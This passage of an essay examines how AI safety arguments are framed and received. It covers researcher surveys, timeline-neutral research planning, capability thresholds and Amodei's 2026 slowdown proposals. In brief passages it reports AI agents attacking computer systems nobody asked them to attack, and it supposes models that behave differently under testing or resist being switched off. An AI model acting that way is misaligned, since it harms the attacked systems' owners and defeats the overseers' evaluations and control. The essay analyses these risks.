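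The story is better evidence against the view that no leading conference would accept a paper about AGI, since one had done so by 2024. ICML also later became more open to arguments about the future. Its *2026 position papers* include one that disputes METR's finding that AI capabilities have grown exponentially. Because that paper argues that progress is slower, we can't infer from its acceptance how the conference would treat another warning about the loss of human control.

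### Testing the texts on researchers

In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 machine learning researchers to read or watch introductions to AI safety. They picked the researchers at random from people who had published at three leading conferences. The researchers rated each introduction from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, agreed with it and learned from it. Eight introductions made the final ranking.

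Steinhardt's blog series *More Is Different for AI* ranked first, and Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI ranked last. The researchers often complained about philosophy, speculation and a focus on existential risk or fear, and asked for empirical evidence. So far this supports the neutral framing and matches the mood Conn reported from the 2016 symposia.

The second-ranked item complicates this. In that talk, Gates discussed alignment and existential risk throughout, but did so by reporting what other AI researchers had said in interviews. Perhaps researchers objected more to abstract argument than to the subject. Or perhaps they were being polite because Gates was running the study and had not yet paid them. Gates doubted that politeness was the reason, because they had been quite willing to criticise the materials.

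Reputation may matter too. Steinhardt, Schulman and Russell were established AI researchers, whereas Carlsmith is a philosopher. A commenter on the study, *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, suggested showing people the same texts with the authors' names swapped. Gates agreed that status was probably important but did not expect to have the resources to test it.

Another commenter made the more basic objection that Gates and Burns had asked whether people liked and agreed with a text, so an essay that had nothing to do with AI risk could have won. In his four posts, Steinhardt mostly argues that large AI systems can behave in surprising new ways, and he discusses the risks only in the last one. A researcher can agree with all of that and still think nobody needs to prepare for superintelligence.

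Field's survey came closer to measuring persuasion, because the experts rated nine statements about AI both before and after reading a short text. A computer assigned each person one of four texts at random:

- Russell's explanation of why advanced AI might pursue the wrong objectives.
- A well-known warning by Bill Joy about dangerous technologies, mostly other than AI.
- Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic scenario of AI in the near future.
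- A magazine article about preventing the misuse of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

Field found a slight shift towards concern, but it was too small to rule out chance, and the four texts had similar effects. The readers found Russell's text the most convincing. Only 87 of the 111 experts reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per text, so the study could have detected only a large difference. The results make it unlikely that one short reading of any kind transforms experts' views, but they can't show whether a neutral agenda works slightly better than a frightening one, which could still matter across thousands of researchers.

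Longer and more direct arguments may be more persuasive. Gates had earlier interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI, including the alignment problem and the reasons an AI system might have to avoid being switched off. Five to six months later, 51% reported that the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs. These were self-reports, and Gates had no comparison group that discussed only everyday faults. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers stop listening as soon as someone raises the larger danger.

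Researchers who test open warnings also have to avoid audiences that already agree. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event on the subject at Harvard, the audience put the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average. AI researchers averaged 16.2% on a similar question in 2023. High attendance at such an event shows that worried people will come to hear about the danger, but it is very little evidence of whether the argument persuades anyone else.

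### Support without belief

A neutral case can persuade people only of what it claims. In Field's survey, 77% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks, and 42% thought that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. If everyone answered all three questions, at least 20% thought that researchers should be concerned but that the risks were overstated, and at least 19% thought that researchers should be concerned but that AGI was too far away to worry about.

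These people are not necessarily confused, since the 2009 AAAI panel held much the same pair of views. But they would probably support a modest research programme and oppose anything more expensive.

Commenters on Gates and Burns's study disagreed about whether this matters. One guessed that a typical researcher who read Steinhardt's posts would continue their career as before, whereas someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn the basic arguments for catastrophe. Another replied that an uncontroversial introduction might get researchers thinking, and that some months later they might be more open to the larger claim or even work it out themselves. A third was alarmed by the whole discussion and wanted people to choose arguments for being true rather than convincing. None of them had data on what the 28 researchers did next.

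The neutral framing may also have left people who already accepted the larger claim with little to work from. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), published four years after *Concrete Problems*, stated that, to its authors' knowledge, no technical research agenda had explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. *ARCHES* discussed the risk openly, but addressed researchers who were already interested in it and did not try to persuade anyone else.

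The AI Impacts surveys are a rough test of the hope that support for ordinary safety research leads to belief in the larger danger. In 2016, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. In 2023, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the median chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was also 5%. Over the same period, the share of researchers who wanted safety research to have higher priority rose by 21 percentage points.

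The comparison is imperfect because the questions differed and AI Impacts did not follow the same people from one survey to the next. Some researchers who began with robustness or oversight may well have become more worried as they worked. But if many did, this had not moved the median by 2023.

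## Can a research or policy plan stay neutral about capability and dates?

Most of the AI researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 wanted safety research to have a higher priority. That is enough agreement to start a research programme, but whoever runs it has to decide what to do first and how much to spend, and governments may have to decide whether companies should stop building more capable systems. A case for research that stays neutral about capability and dates helps with only some of these decisions.

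### Topics, budgets and deadlines

An author with no view about advanced AI can still recommend a research topic. In 2016, for example, Amodei and colleagues recommended studying reward hacking. It already happened in simple systems, so readers didn't need a forecast to see why it was worth studying.

It is harder to stay neutral when recommending a budget, because the insurance argument justifies a large budget only with a claim about how bad a disaster could be.

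The order of work depends on dates. Suppose a laboratory can afford only one of two projects. A monitoring tool would be ready in two years and would lower the chance of disaster by 20%. A method for specifying goals would take ten years but lower it by 60%. If dangerous AI arrives in year five, only the monitoring tool will help, but if it arrives in year fifteen, the other method is much better. Let $q$ be the chance that dangerous AI arrives after year ten, and assume it won't arrive in the first two years. The slower project is the better choice only if

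$$0.6 \times q > 0.2$$

which means that $q$ has to be more than one third. The laboratory can decline to publish an estimate, but if it chooses the monitoring tool, it is acting as if $q$ were lower than that.

Steinhardt could ignore dates when he chose his problems, because a researcher can always work on the next problem with existing systems. A funder choosing between quick and slow projects can't ignore them.

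A recommendation to stop building AI systems needs the most support. Stopping has large downsides, such as delaying useful medicines, so anyone who proposes it has to argue that the next systems could do serious harm and that researchers would use the extra time well. The cleaning-robot problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" don't support either claim.

### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

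Planners often sort AI research into "near-term" and "long-term" work, which looks like a way to acknowledge dates without forecasting any. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that the two labels run together four separate questions:

- Does the research concern existing AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- Does it concern the immediate effects of AI or effects far in the future?
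- Are those effects well understood or speculative?
- Does it cover harms of every size or mainly the largest?

Each answer is a matter of degree, and the four can vary independently. For example, existing software could permanently worsen social inequality, which would be a long-term effect of a present technology. Prunkl and Whittlestone feared that researchers were neglecting such questions because the questions fitted neither label, and they placed most of their own work in this area.

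They also found that people use the labels inconsistently. Brundage had defined near-term issues as those society is dealing with today, and long-term issues as those that arise only, or to a much greater extent, when AI is much more advanced. If Amodei and colleagues were right that reward hacking gets worse as AI improves, it is both near-term and long-term by his definitions.

The labels also hide people's reasons. One person may work on existing AI because they think advanced AI is very far off, and another because they think today's problems are as serious as any that will follow. If both learned that AGI was five years away, the first would have a reason to change jobs and the second might not.

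Prunkl and Whittlestone's main example of the resulting confusion is Etzioni's use of his survey of AAAI Fellows to argue against Bostrom. They think the two men really disagreed about how important the risk was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet, so a better survey about dates would not have settled their disagreement.

The four questions are useful for describing a research plan, but they don't determine which plan to choose. They also leave out takeoff speed, which matters a great deal when judging how long a safety method will stay useful.

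### Open about extinction

Some later authors stated the stakes openly but left the date uncertain. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Andrew Critch and David Krueger focused on human extinction because it is a fairly concrete outcome that nearly everyone wants to avoid. They called the timeline for AI development unknown, and thought that AI could cause extinction without being human-level or able to reason about everything.

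Critch and Krueger's central concept was *prepotence*. A prepotent AI system would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and people would be unable to stop it. This definition concerns power, so Critch and Krueger could discuss the worst outcome without forecasting superintelligence.

Critch and Krueger reported one forecast, from the 2016 survey of AI researchers. Taken together, the respondents gave a 10% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within nine years, and a 50% chance within 45. Respondents from Asia expected this in 30 years and those from North America in 74. Critch and Krueger concluded that it would be prudent to direct "some immediate research attention" to the risks, a conclusion about as modest as that of *Research Priorities*.

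They then described 29 research directions without ranking them, so even an agenda that is explicit about extinction can leave a funder without a first choice. They did discuss the possible side effects of each direction. One of their general worries was that a method that works on present systems but fails on more powerful ones would create a false sense of security.

Hendrycks, who had only hinted at existential risk in "Unsolved Problems", put it in the title of his next guide for researchers. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, wrote that people often consider the risk improbable and that some estimates were below 10% over the next century. They borrowed a formula from safety engineering:

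$$\text{risk} = \frac{\text{hazard} \times \text{exposure} \times \text{vulnerability}}{\text{ability to cope}}$$

A chemical company can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous substances, exposure by building its plant far from towns, and vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing. The multiplication signs show only that the factors interact, so nobody can use the formula to calculate a risk. The last term, the ability to cope, is the important one for AI, because people who have lost control of a very capable system may have none.

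Hendrycks and Mazeika also measured reliability in "nines". A system that works with probability $p$ has

$$k = -\log_{10}(1-p)$$

nines, so 90% reliability is one nine and 99.99% is four. If the chance of an existential catastrophe stays constant from year to year, each extra nine makes civilisation last ten times as long on average. At 1% a year, for example, the average wait for a catastrophe is 100 years, and at 0.1% it is 1,000 years.

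This reason for safety work still depends on a forecast, because it assumes that the yearly chance stays constant. If AI improved so quickly that the chance doubled every year, one extra nine would delay the danger by only $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ years. The extra nine would still be worth having, but people would need another one soon afterwards.

Hendrycks and Mazeika made a better case for planning without a date by comparing safety research to saving for retirement, which people do without knowing what their lives will be like by then. Researchers can similarly create good tests, build safety into systems early, and prepare tools for others to use in a crisis. They don't need to know when the crisis will come, although someone who thinks it is close will want to prepare the tools first.

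### Betting on several futures

Anthropic, an AI company that Amodei and Olah co-founded in 2021, planned around a different uncertainty in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). It declined to assume how difficult AI safety would turn out to be, and described three possibilities:

1. Safety is fairly easy, and existing methods are nearly enough. The main dangers are then misuse and the effects of AI on society.
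2. Safety is difficult but possible, so a catastrophe is plausible unless researchers do a great deal of work.
3. Nobody can make very capable AI safe. Anthropic would then collect evidence of this and warn the world not to build it.

Anthropic spread its research over these cases, but it was not neutral about dates or speed. The same document argued that AI could have an enormous effect within the following decade.

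Dividing effort works well for research, because a laboratory can give 60% of its staff to one case and 20% to each of the others. It works less well for deciding whether to build a more capable model, which may be right if safety is easy and disastrous if safety is impossible. A company can build more slowly, but it can't divide that decision in proportion to its uncertainty.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind stated its assumption that AI developers would keep using broadly the same methods. The table shows four other assumptions and how they affect the plan.

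| Assumption | Consequence for research |
|---|---|
| AI will not stop at human level | People will need help from AI to oversee AI |
| The date is very uncertain, but powerful AI is plausible by 2030 | Prefer methods that engineers can quickly add to existing training |
| AI may speed up AI research | Safety researchers may have to use AI as well |
| Small increases in effort or computing power will not cause huge jumps in capability | Test safety methods on each new system and correct them |

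Taylor had also listed assumptions for MIRI's 2016 agenda, but Google DeepMind's plan was more useful to critics because it connected each assumption to a choice. For example, someone who expects powerful AI in 2060 can object to the plan's preference for quick methods and still agree that people will need help with oversight.

Google DeepMind's assumption that capability will grow without jumps is about growth relative to the resources that go into AI, so it does little to limit how fast capability grows per year. If AI did most AI research, ten years' worth of effort might fit into one year. Progress would still be continuous in Google DeepMind's sense, but people would have a tenth of the time to correct each method.

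### Thresholds and resilience

A policy can avoid naming a date by tying safeguards to a level of capability, so that they apply whenever a model reaches it. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to testing its models for dangerous abilities, such as giving serious help with biological weapons. A model that crossed a threshold would need stronger protections, and Anthropic would pause if it could not provide them.

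Tying a plan to capability thresholds rather than dates is probably the best way to stay neutral about timelines, but it requires judging which abilities are dangerous and having tests that can detect them. A model that recognises tests and behaves differently during them might cross a threshold unnoticed.

Whether a threshold works also depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose a company starts building a safeguard when its tests show an early warning sign, and the work takes a year. If AI takes 18 months to get from the warning sign to the threshold, the safeguard is ready six months early. If AI takes six months, the company has to wait six months or continue without the safeguard. A company that expects fast progress should therefore start building before any warning sign, and that decision relies on a forecast.

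In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommended that governments make society more resilient, so that it can withstand and recover from harm. Their proposals included requiring companies to report accidents, protecting whistleblowers and strengthening defences against cyberattacks. Such measures help whether the harm comes from a very capable system, a badly designed one or a criminal. Narayanan and Kapoor were wary of trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because this would concentrate power and could make society more fragile.

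The hospitals whose software hides contamination can recover this way if they still employ people who know how to inspect wards by eye. Resilience is less reassuring against a permanent loss of control, because recovery is impossible by definition. It can still help if it stops smaller failures from growing into one.

Narayanan and Kapoor were not neutral about speed either. They expected AI to change the economy over decades, because organisations take a long time to adopt new technology. Their proposals also make sense under many other views of AI, but their confidence that resilience would be enough depends partly on change being that slow.

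### Could safety research make AI more dangerous?

The plans so far treat the arrival of advanced AI as something safety researchers prepare for, but the researchers' work might also affect when it arrives.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argued that making AI systems behave well also makes them better products, which attracts money and speeds up progress. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which worked on Atari games and then on language models. Earlier chatbots had often been offensive, but this method made ChatGPT polite enough for the public and governments to accept, and its success helped start a very expensive race to build more powerful AI.

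Nielsen thought the danger came from the power of advanced AI, whether or not people controlled it. An obedient system could help a doomsday cult design a virus. A company can train its own model to refuse, but other people can undo that training. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that he could tune an openly available model to give much more help with making pandemic agents for a few hundred dollars. Nielsen therefore preferred work that strengthens institutions and defences outside the AI companies.

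Christiano, who had led the development of the method, defended it in a 2023 essay. He thought the companies would have found something similar anyway, and that holding it back would have hidden how capable the models already were, making later progress more sudden. Nobody can test these counterfactual claims. Nielsen's claim that the method helped ChatGPT succeed is plausible, but that doesn't show how much sooner dangerous AI will arrive as a result, or whether the safety gained was worth it.

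The objection also applies much more to some research than to others. A technique that makes a chatbot pleasant to use helps sell it, while a system for reporting accidents mostly doesn't. Hendrycks and Mazeika had already warned in 2022 that naive safety work could backfire. They wanted researchers to improve the balance between safety and capability, so a method that made AI 10% safer and 50% more capable might not count as progress.

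Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne's *AI Safety* (2024), which has the subtitle "A Climb to Armageddon?", contains a more general argument. A climber four feet above the ground is certain to fall sooner or later, and asks for chalk to improve her grip. With the chalk she will climb higher before she falls, and may die instead of breaking a few bones. It would be kinder to refuse. The argument about AI has the same four premises:

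1. A serious safety failure will happen. The paper defines a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things are likely to be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People shouldn't do things that they expect to make the world worse.

The conclusion depends on how fast the potential damage grows. Suppose the first failure comes in year three without safety measures and in year eight with them. If the potential damage doubles every year from a starting value of 1, the early failure causes 8 units of damage and the late one 256. Even if the safety measures had a 90% chance of preventing the late failure, which relaxes the first premise, the expected damage would be 25.6, more than three times as much as without them. If the potential damage grows by only 10% a year, the early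 failure causes 1.33 units of damage and the late one 2.14. With the same 90% chance of prevention, the expected damage from the late failure falls to 0.21, and the safety measures are clearly worthwhile.

One reply Cappelen and colleagues considered was that safety can improve faster than danger. They answered that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfection is much harder to achieve than destruction. Another was to limit the damage after a failure. They thought this could help in ordinary cases but would face the same obstacles against very powerful AI.

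They also discussed a case that exposes a weakness in their argument. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, in that order, and you can save only the village. If you do, the first attack will hit the town and be worse. You should obviously save the village anyway, because what matters is the total harm. The argument about the climber counts only the first fall.

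Cappelen and colleagues replied that nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen, and that a small early disaster might persuade people to prevent them. An early disaster could have that effect, but this is an additional assumption. If people would learn nothing from an early AI failure, allowing it would only add to the deaths. Their argument is therefore a reason to ask whether a particular safety measure hides warnings or speeds up development, but not a good reason to oppose safety research in general.

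### Amodei's forecast

Amodei told Wiblin in 2017 that nobody really knew how fast AI would progress after reaching human level. By 2026 he was Anthropic's chief executive and was making policy proposals that depended on how fast AI advances. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compared politicians to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. He wrote that in four years AI models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

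Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. He believed that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

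He did not think the world should have slowed down earlier. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense, because the models were too weak to deceive or manipulate people significantly. Studying the dangers in those models would have been like studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". By 2026 he considered the models a "gold mine" for safety research, and thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

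This is in some tension with *Concrete Problems*, which in 2016 recommended experiments on much weaker systems. The two positions are compatible, because a few researchers can study weak systems at little expense, while slowing down a whole industry is worthwhile only when the extra time is valuable. But Amodei's advice now depended on how capable AI had become and what it would soon be able to do, so he could not have concluded from the neutral argument for research that 2023 was too early to slow down and 2026 was not.

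The argument depends heavily on his forecast of 6 to 12 months, which he offered as a worry rather than a measurement. If such a swarm is ten years away, the case for immediate action is weaker. However, readers can check his forecast against events, which they could not do with *Concrete Problems* because it contained no dates.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) referred back to his 2016 work and proposed principles for legislation. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thought the risk depended on how people built it. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, one proposal would block the training or use of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. A qualified agency would set the thresholds,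 and Amodei did not suggest what they should be.

Amodei was more specific about AI that improves AI. His plan would bar a company from using a much more capable new model to help build the next one for an initial 60 to 90 days, except for safety work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic would start with a shorter wait of 14 days, which could grow over time. Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

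Such a wait slows AI development proportionally more when development is already fast. If each generation of models takes a year to build, a 14-day wait adds at most 4% to the cycle, and a 90-day wait adds at most 25%. If AI has shortened the cycle to 90 days, the same waits add at most 16% and 100%. Amodei would allow the agency to extend the waiting period, so the law would not have to rely permanently on one forecast, but somebody would still have to choose the period's initial length.

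Critics disputed different parts of Amodei's case. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes the congressman Greg Casar, who had a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Amodei had called a pause infeasible and undesirable. He did not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he expected great benefits from it, and he believed that people could build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi complained that Amodei did not explain why he thought it could be built safely, and wanted to know whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country and company. Amodei's answer would show whether he opposed a pause mainly because of China or because he trusted Anthropic's methods.

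### A plateau or an acceleration

The evidence in 2026 left room for forecasts other than Amodei's. The International AI Safety Report, a review chaired by Yoshua Bengio and published that February, considered several paths to 2030 plausible. Progress might slow or plateau, continue at the same pace, or accelerate sharply if AI began to speed up AI research. Bengio had likewise declined in 2015 to say whether AI research would hit a wall.

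The review described an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, they may choose rules that don't work, and if they wait for proof, the harm may come first. Presenting a range of plausible paths is honest, but a government that wants to prepare for all of them still has to decide how much to spend on each.

Researchers' forecasts have changed but still differ widely. The 2016 survey implied an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by about 2061. In the 2023 survey, the year was 2047. In 2025, MIRI's researchers expected this much sooner.

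Even the 2047 forecast depends heavily on how the question is worded. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task, and others when machines would be able to do every job. The questions are almost the same, because a job consists of tasks, but the combined answer was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for jobs.
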